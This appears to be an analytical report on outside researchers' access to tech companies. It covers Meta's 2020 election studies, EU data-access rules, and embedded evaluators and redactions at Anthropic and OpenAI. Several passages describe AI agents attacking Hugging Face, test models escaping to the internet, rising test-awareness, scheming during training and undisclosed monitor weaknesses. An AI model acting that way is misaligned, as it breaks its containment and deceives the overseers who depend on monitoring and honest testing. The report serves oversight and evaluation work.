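In August 2020, Facebook announced a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election (Facebook, 2020). Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and picked 15 more researchers, according to Tech Policy Press. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. The partners registered their plans in advance and asked users for consent. They also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe and comment publicly.

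The academics proposed and chose the research questions and study designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The lead authors, all academics, had the final say over the text. Meta's staff handled the raw data on individual users. The academics could check code and watch by screen share as Meta's researchers ran an analysis, but could not copy the data to their own computers to explore it.

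Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner, who spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings and conducted 41 interviews, called the arrangement "independence by permission". He told Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023) that he found the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement.

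Wagner gave several reasons. Meta let the academics study existing options, such as switching off the algorithm that ranks posts, but not invent new features that might reduce polarisation. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Once, academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said that they could have used network data, and that another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Researchers who can't look through the data themselves have to know what to ask for.

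Meta's staff had told Wagner that the experiments would probably show the smallest effects, and they also recommended finishing those first. The first four papers led to headlines favourable to Facebook. Experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several sources of data, which could innocently explain the recommendation, and the academics agreed to the order.

A more serious problem emerged in 2024. One of the four papers compared people who saw Facebook's usual ranked feed with people who saw the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which suggested that the algorithm protected people from misinformation. But the paper did not report that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election, many of them intended to push down unreliable news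 and claims of voter fraud.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of the changes using a separate set of Meta's data. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that began on 3 November, partway through the experiment. They argued that the changes might account for a considerable part of the experiment's result.

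If the share of untrustworthy content in the time-ordered feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The ranked feed would still have had less untrustworthy content than the time-ordered feed, but by 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not apply throughout. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo that Jackson co-wrote, which covers 12 of the 63 changes. Meta switched some of these off in late November or December and on again after the attack on the US Capitol in January. It gave Congress the full list, but the list is not public, so outside researchers cannot do the calculation properly.

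Meta replied that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner told the editor of *Science*, which had published the paper, that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The researchers stood by their conclusions. They said they had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might give different results, and agreed that readers should not apply its findings to other periods. *Science* decided that the paper did not need a correction but published an editorial about the problem, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

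There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and it had another obvious reason to make them during a tense election. But Meta was free to alter what the researchers were studying after they had committed to a preregistered plan. The same could happen in a three-month study of a chatbot if the developer changed the filters or hidden instructions in the second month. Outside researchers need a dated log of such changes, and the access agreement should require the developer to keep one.

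Companies can also stop giving researchers access. Meta ran no similar project for the 2024 election and closed an important research tool that August, as US Senator Ed Markey complained in a letter to the company.

### Access through a regulator

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can require a very large online platform or search engine to give data to researchers the regulator has vetted. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure.

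Suppose a psychologist in Portugal wants to know whether a video platform based in Ireland steers teenagers towards extreme diets. The psychologist first has to consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. The platform must publish a catalogue of the data it holds. The catalogue can be incomplete, but researchers may request data it doesn't list.

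The psychologist then applies through an EU website to either the Irish or the Portuguese regulator. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* explains that if the Portuguese regulator receives the application, it makes an initial assessment and forwards it to the Irish regulator, which makes the final decision. The psychologist has to show that they belong to a research organisation, have no relevant commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose who is paying for the study, explain why it needs the data, and promise to publish the results free of charge.

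Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the platform a "reasoned request" or tells the psychologist why it can't. The regulator may take longer if it explains the delay. The request specifies what data the platform must provide, in what form and between which dates. If the data are sensitive, the regulator can require the psychologist to analyse them in a secure environment without taking a copy. The regulator also publishes a summary of each request, so other researchers can see what it has approved.

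The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if sharing them would create significant security or confidentiality problems. Commercial concerns may justify tighter precautions but not an automatic refusal. If the platform disagrees with the regulator's answer, it has five working days to propose mediation, at its own expense. Appointing a mediator can take another 20 working days and the mediation up to 40. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and if the talks fail, its decision stands. Either side can still go to court.

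This is much better than independence by permission because the company can't choose the researcher. The Commission also lists test results for new features and logs of changes to moderation systems among the data researchers may request, so a vetted researcher could have asked for something like Meta's list of emergency changes. But the procedure is slow and covers only research on "systemic risks" in the EU or on measures to reduce them. Tech Policy Press notes that much depends on how regulators interpret "systemic risks".

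Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to services that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines, not to AI models as such. It would cover a chatbot if the Commission designated that service, and it would probably cover an AI feature inside a designated social network. But a developer that only sells a model to other businesses or uses it internally has no duty under Article 40 to give researchers access. The procedure also isn't designed to give researchers a model without its safeguards. A law for AI research would need to add that kind of access and require much stricter security checks than a study of social media videos does.

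### Practical problems

Impartial selection rules can still be unfair. Article 40 requires researchers seeking vetted access to be affiliated with a research organisation, which excludes independent testers, some of whom are very good at finding jailbreaks. The 2020 academics protected their independence by refusing Meta's money, but Wagner pointed out that researchers in many countries could not afford to refuse it. If more qualified people apply than a programme can admit, drawing lots among them would at least prevent favouritism.

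Privacy is harder to protect in chatbot records than in most data. Deleting the account name does little to protect a user who has typed out a medical history and named an employer. Researchers can work around this by having their analysis run where the data is stored and taking away only totals, such as the share of conversations in which a user mentions self-harm. But if the developer's staff run the analysis, outsiders are in the same position as the 2020 academics. The Digital Services Act allows a third party to operate the secure environment, which seems the better choice for chatbots too.

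Researchers who find something dangerous often don't know whom they should tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that a flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on the model, as well as its developer. OpenAI selects which applicants can join its reward scheme for biological risks and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It is sensible to keep a working method of extracting weapons instructions secret, but harder to justify concealing that the method worked or how long the company took to fix the flaw.

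Outsiders can't repeat a study if the developer has withdrawn the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access, meaning that researchers can keep using a version after newer ones replace it. They also warn that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that evaluators test a version customers never receive. A developer could keep each major version available to approved researchers for, say, two years, with its original settings and filters. This would cost money and require the developer to keep old models secure, but without it, a developer could dismiss an embarrassing finding by saying that the model no longer exists.

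Small groups may have permission to study a model but lack the computing power. If a test has 500 tasks, each needs 20 attempts, and an AI agent costs $3 per attempt, one run costs $30,000 and comparing four versions of the model costs $120,000, excluding salaries. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warned that access programmes could deepen existing inequalities among researchers. Under the Digital Services Act, the operator of a secure environment must provide enough computing power for the project. AI access programmes could copy this rule by awarding enough credits at the start to finish the registered study, so that a team with worrying early results doesn't have to ask the developer for more.

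## Evaluators working inside the company

Outside researchers see only what a developer sends them, even when it grants generous access. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices and on its laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such arrangements in autumn 2026, on very different terms.

### What tests on a finished model miss

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Outside teams tested whether GPT-5 could plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it would deceive people or undermine their oversight.

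Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, thinks external testing is meaningful only if evaluators are embedded in the company. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, gives three reasons. First, some of the most serious dangers may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before its public release. For instance, a model with its own aims might tamper with the training of its successor. Second, the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

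Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. It happened during an internal evaluation, so a test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent it. Such a test might still have revealed the same tendency, but not how well OpenAI was containing its agents.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases. Anthropic disclosed that models in its cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations because the test machines were misconfigured. Questioning the model, however extensively, would not uncover a mistake like that.

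Training also produces evidence that may not be visible in the finished model. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that the rate of remarks by OpenAI's o3 about being in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Signs of scheming can also appear partway through training and then disappear. An evaluator who sees only the final version would not know that these signs had appeared, or whether training had removed the behaviour or taught the model to stop writing down its reasons.

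Letting evaluators work inside the company can be safer for a developer than sending its records out. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote access often means exposing passwords and keys over the internet, where thieves could steal them, while an evaluator on a company laptop need not take anything out of the building. A copy made for outsiders would also soon be out of date, because internal systems change so often.

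### The first visits

METR made the first visit in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The evaluator found several that nobody had known about, and Anthropic fixed one in less than a day. METR described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good reason to have evaluators work inside the company.

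In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, went to OpenAI to investigate the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions about earlier versions of their report. Even so, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. One person from each group also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, and METR reported in October that they too had found new weaknesses.

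These visits are strong evidence that evaluators working inside a company can find faults its own staff have missed. They are weaker evidence about reluctant companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to every visit and its subject. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may invite evaluators mainly when they expect favorable findings. The Hugging Face investigation does not fit that pattern, since OpenAI agreed to it after very bad publicity.

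### From pledges to contracts

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team desks, company laptops, "ongoing access", and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

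More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
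2. **Variety.** The developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them make their disagreements known.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence, apart from narrow and time-limited redactions, and can speak freely to the company's board.
4. **Protection.** The developer does not retaliate against unflattering findings, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
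5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as senior staff who do comparable work, and can talk to employees one to one.

Some of the signatories work for METR and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, so they were setting conditions for work they hoped to do themselves. They have an interest in generous terms, but they also know better than most which restrictions ruin a study.

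OpenAI published its own list four days later. It named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

In October Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's, and METR used internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic has since also announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

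OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling commitments it made under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but still reads them as a retreat. Both judgements seem right, since the agreements can fulfil the White House commitments and still fall short of Altman's pledge.

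### The terms compared

The table sets Amodei's pledge beside three of OpenAI's agreements.

| | Anthropic, as pledged | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Two assessments planned, length unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Number of staff | A team, size unclear | Six | Unclear | Unclear |
| The question, and who sets it | Whether Anthropic follows its stated safety practices; unclear who picks the topics | Four questions that Apollo had already published, within limits on access | Misbehaviour in one training run; METR sets priorities within it | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are; both sides agreed the subject |
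| Models and records | Similar to those open to internal risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Who approves the evaluator's staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Access to employees | Similar to an internal team's | Pre-approved employees; others only with OpenAI's involvement | Unclear | Unclear |
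| Appeals | Unclear | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

Goodfire's agreement is different. Its researchers will examine the internal workings of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training, and the results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it does little to help outsiders judge OpenAI.

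According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to the models' chains of thought and to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly. Charnock and colleagues would go further and have the developer grant every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the evaluator.

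OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The other three organisations probably faced similar checks. A veto over individuals can be reasonable. Even international nuclear inspectors need the consent of the country they inspect, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a developer could use a security check to keep out a well-known critic, so it should have to give its reasons to someone other than the evaluator it has rejected.

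When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This process is better than the arrangement for the March visit to Anthropic, for which METR's public report described no formal way to escalate a concern. But every step is still inside OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved concerns to go to a government body eventually, though they concede this will be hard to arrange while developers take part voluntarily.

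### Measured against the open letter

OpenAI comes closest to meeting the letter's condition that evaluators be varied. It chose four organisations with different skills, while Anthropic has two, METR and Accenture. Two of OpenAI's four, Apollo and METR, will look for misbehaviour that arises in training. If their conclusions differ, readers will learn how much the findings depend on the evaluator.

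Independence is harder to assess. Transluce and METR are nonprofits that neither developer controls, and Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot. Goodfire's independence is doubtful because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Neither company fully meets the condition on openness. Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions limited their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the agreement. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and studying those models is one of the main reasons for evaluators to work inside the company. Anthropic falls short because it made heavy cuts to METR's October assessment.

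Protection from retaliation may be the weakest point at both companies. A developer can punish an evaluator without suing, by not inviting it back. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. The terms Transluce lists include no promise about lawsuits and no guaranteed funding. Transluce takes no fee, which helps a little because OpenAI cannot threaten to withhold one.

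Anthropic nominally meets the open letter's condition on access, but OpenAI does not. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter eight weeks before Transluce announced terms that fell short of it. However, an evaluator that rejects poor terms may simply be replaced by a less demanding one. It is probably better to accept the terms and describe their faults publicly, provided nobody later advertises the result as employee-level scrutiny.

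### How scope decides the result

The first phase of METR's work at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Within that run, METR can choose what to look for and design its own experiments. The run is a sensible place to start because a fault in it could affect some of the company's most capable models, but covering only one run limits what METR can find.

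Suppose a developer carries out 20 training runs in a year, and in two of them a flaw in the scoring teaches the model to hide its mistakes. Evaluators who study one run at random have a 90% chance of getting a sound one. They could read every transcript from that run, make no errors, and truthfully report that they found nothing. If they studied ten random runs, they would still miss both faulty ones about 24% of the time.

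A developer that helps choose which training run evaluators examine can unintentionally affect how likely they are to find faults. Its staff may have watched the largest run most carefully, so that run could have fewer faults than a smaller one that a junior team set up in a hurry. It could also have more, because longer training gives a model more chances to learn unwanted behavior. Evaluators who can examine only the largest run cannot tell whether it has more or fewer faults than the smaller ones.

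Evaluators can't find some faults by examining training runs, because they occur after training. Staff might give the model access to systems it doesn't need, for example, or ignore warnings about what it does there. Evaluators would find these faults only by looking at how the company uses the model.

A narrow study can give a developer bad news but very little reassurance. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's control, that strong tests reveal no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. A single clear attempt would refute the claim about internal use, even if evaluators had looked at only one team's work for a week,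 but finding no attempt in that week would barely support the claim.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is meant to examine all four claims, in two stages. By early December, Apollo was complaining that its access was too narrow for this. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had confined the job to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already called the terms too weak for an embedded evaluation that outsiders could trust. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

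If Meinke's description is right, they are probably correct, because records from one part of training cannot establish what a model did later in internal use. OpenAI's description sounds broader. For the first stage, it offered "selected" models and "relevant" training data, along with monitoring records, computing power and researchers to provide context. Both accounts could be accurate, since much depends on who selects the models and decides which data are relevant. The complaint came early in a four-month project, and OpenAI may widen the access in the second stage.

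### OpenAI's reasons for the limits

OpenAI has defended its terms. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims.

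The lack of standards is only a partly convincing reason. The open letter had proposed a standard two months earlier, and Altman had used the phrase "employee-like access" before anyone defined it. But the letter is vague about which records an evaluator needs for a given question, and a six-week trial is a reasonable way to find out.

The stronger arguments for caution are that evaluators inside a company may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work, and that their notes could end up in court. A judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that volunteers for scrutiny takes on legal and reputational risks that a rival can avoid by refusing. They still think a developer largely has to accept these risks, because scrutiny that could never uncover anything embarrassing would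 be worthless.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to restrict evaluators than it seems. An ordinary employee may be able to leave for a competitor and take knowledge of those secrets along. A well-designed contract could make outside evaluators a smaller risk than employees by barring them from working for a competitor for a fixed period. OpenAI's rules for the pilots include such cooling-off periods.

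The restrictions on talking to staff are the hardest to justify. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and is not on the pre-approved list. An engineer who believes a manager has ignored a danger therefore could not discuss it with the evaluators without the company knowing, and many engineers in that position would keep quiet. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but they can only ask for people they know about, and they may not know about the engineer's concern.

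Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI has a better case for withholding these messages, because they mix safety matters with personal information and business plans that are difficult to separate out. A developer could open the channels used by its safety and monitoring teams and leave the rest closed.

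Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak in October, so his opinion is not neutral, but it is consistent with the published terms.

### Growing close to the host

Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions. They may also hesitate to embarrass someone they like, or hope for a job at the company. The current pilots at OpenAI are probably too short for much of this to happen, and an evaluator who visits for six weeks is more likely to miss something because they know too little than because they have made friends. The danger is greater with ongoing access of the kind Amodei promised.

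Other industries have long faced this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and American bank supervisors have a permanent presence at the largest banks. Permanent inspectors can see normal operations without giving the operator time to prepare. They also learn enough about those operations to notice changes. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of AI developers for similar reasons.

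Nuclear regulators reduce the risk of familiarity partly by rotating inspectors before they become too attached. A newcomer asks about things the previous inspector had stopped noticing. Cooling-off periods address the risk that inspectors may go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

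These remedies are harder to apply in AI. A new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, which may change again before they finish, and few people are qualified to rotate in. Replacing one of two evaluators at a time would ensure that one of them always knew the systems. Where there are too few people for rotation, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' peers outside the company periodically review the findings. They advise against excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, because so many experts have them.

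Evaluators can also become familiar with a company before they work inside it. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, so it may now have to judge the results of methods it helped examine. Its public complaint about the pilot suggests that this history has not made it reluctant to criticize.

An evaluator's presence may also lead employees to choose their words more carefully, or to move awkward discussions to places where the evaluator can't follow them. This should fade as employees get used to the evaluator, which is another advantage of a long stay, but an evaluator who tries hard to keep a distance may learn less.

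The comparison with nuclear plants fails because a developer can send its evaluators away, which is the reason Gyges gave about banks. Evaluators therefore have a stronger reason than temptation to get on well with their host, since they may lose their access if they don't. Rotating evaluators cannot solve this, because the replacements will come from an organisation that also needs the developer's invitation.

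## Who decides what is published

Evaluators who depend on a developer's invitation usually have to accept its publication terms too. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access it called unprecedented, and Anthropic then cut most of the best evidence from METR's report. OpenAI has set different limits for the organisations in its pilots.

### Five kinds of restriction

Suppose an evaluator runs the imagined virus study on a model that the company uses only internally, and the result is the same as before. An engineer also mentions that the team stopped improving its prompts once the early scores looked reassuring.

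| Restriction | What the developer can do | What readers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publication veto | Stop the whole report | Everything, perhaps even the fact that the study took place |
| Redaction right | Remove passages | The figures, so that "some increase" could mean almost anything |
| Delay | Hold the report back for a time | The result, while people are still deciding whether to rely on the model |
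| Ban on a subject | Rule out a topic before work starts | The whole study, because the model is internal |
| Rule on quoting employees | Keep out what staff say unless the company confirms it | The engineer's remark, which suggests that the model could do better |

A veto is formally the most powerful of these, but it is hard to suppress a whole report without anyone noticing. Anthropic held a veto in spring 2026 and did not use it. In October it held another, over the review of its August report by Jurkovic and colleagues. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments led only to small changes in wording and method. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses METR writes under the wider access announced that month, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

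Developers are more likely to use a right to redact a report than a right to suppress it, because removing a paragraph attracts far less attention. Some cuts are reasonable. METR judged that Anthropic's cuts to its 2025 sabotage report were justified on balance. In its study of AI agents at four companies, METR told readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

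A ban on publishing about a subject can also discourage research into it. An evaluator with a small team and six weeks has little reason to spend two of those weeks on a question it can never write about.

Delaying publication makes sense for findings that someone could use to attack a company, such as a hole in a monitoring system, but not for findings like a badly worded survey. OpenAI's rules for the pilots include "responsible disclosure periods", an idea from computer security, where researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

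### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

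METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR got more access than it expected, though it did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

The main evidence METR could publish was a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The score is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

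The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Work that used to take Anthropic a year would take about eleven months at 1.1, which is a small change, and about four months at 2.9.

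Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Taken literally, these estimates mean that Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. With the same 80% share, AI would add about a quarter of the old pace if the overall rate were 1.3, and 1.6 times the old pace if it were 3.

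The interviews help explain how this could happen. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

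METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the figures of 12 and 2 are less contradictory than they look. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for training runs that AI doesn't shorten. The project then takes 54% as long as before (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

AP (2026) summarised the assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. That is close, but it omits that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. METR was unsure how far gains on such tasks carry over to work where nobody can say in advance what a good answer would be.

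### What Anthropic cut

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The omitted estimates of algorithmic progress matter because they could help explain the acceleration. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so better methods are an obvious candidate. The omitted evidence on bottlenecks matters because it bears on whether the pace will continue. The pace may level off if Anthropic's researchers will soon be waiting for chips, whatever their AI can do.

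*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) lists among METR's central conclusions that no bottleneck has been observed. The analysis behind that conclusion is not available to anyone who wants to check it.

Even so, without the table, readers might have assumed that METR's verdict rested mainly on the benchmark scores. METR's overall estimate of about 2 is also close to the benchmark estimate of 1.9, so the withheld evidence probably did not strongly support a very different figure. It may have made a very small acceleration look less likely, since the benchmark analysis alone allows a figure as low as 1.1 and the lowest figure METR mentioned in its overall judgement was 1.3. This inference is weak because METR reached the two ranges in different ways.

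Readers can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the withheld evidence. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. METR's own team was not unanimous. An honest summary would have been almost as useful as the original if the evidence had been a simple count, but other scientists need to see the evidence when experts disagree about what it means.

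Cuts made for commercial reasons may also bias the published evidence. A company would especially want to hide a method that has greatly sped up its research, so the evidence may understate the acceleration. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. But records of failed experiments are also worth hiding, because rivals could use them to avoid the same mistakes, and cutting those records could make the evidence overstate the acceleration.

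Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the cuts made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, Brinsa reports. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up could add to that danger. This justifies withholding a technique, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold a rough estimate of the technique's effect. Outsiders can't tell how many of the cuts were of each kind. METR reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

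METR had planned for the assessment to cover how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. A developer that stops an analysis before it produces a finding has nothing to redact, and readers know about this case only because METR disclosed it. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

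### The public and private wording of the August report

On the same day, 5 November, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the private and public versions, which gave different impressions of how fast Anthropic was moving.

In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. The company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

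METR is right about this. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and no method of measuring research speed is anywhere near that precise. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3. Anthropic can say in its defence that its best guess was below 2 and that it suspected even this was too high. But it left its own doubt out of the public sentence, and it is hard to see which trade secret the omission protected. A competitor who already knew that Anthropic's research was "significantly faster" would have learned very little from the words "possibly by more than 2".

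METR said the text described all the redactions important to the review's conclusions, so METR could openly document the difference in wording. If no outsider had read both versions, the public would have had no reason to suspect a difference.

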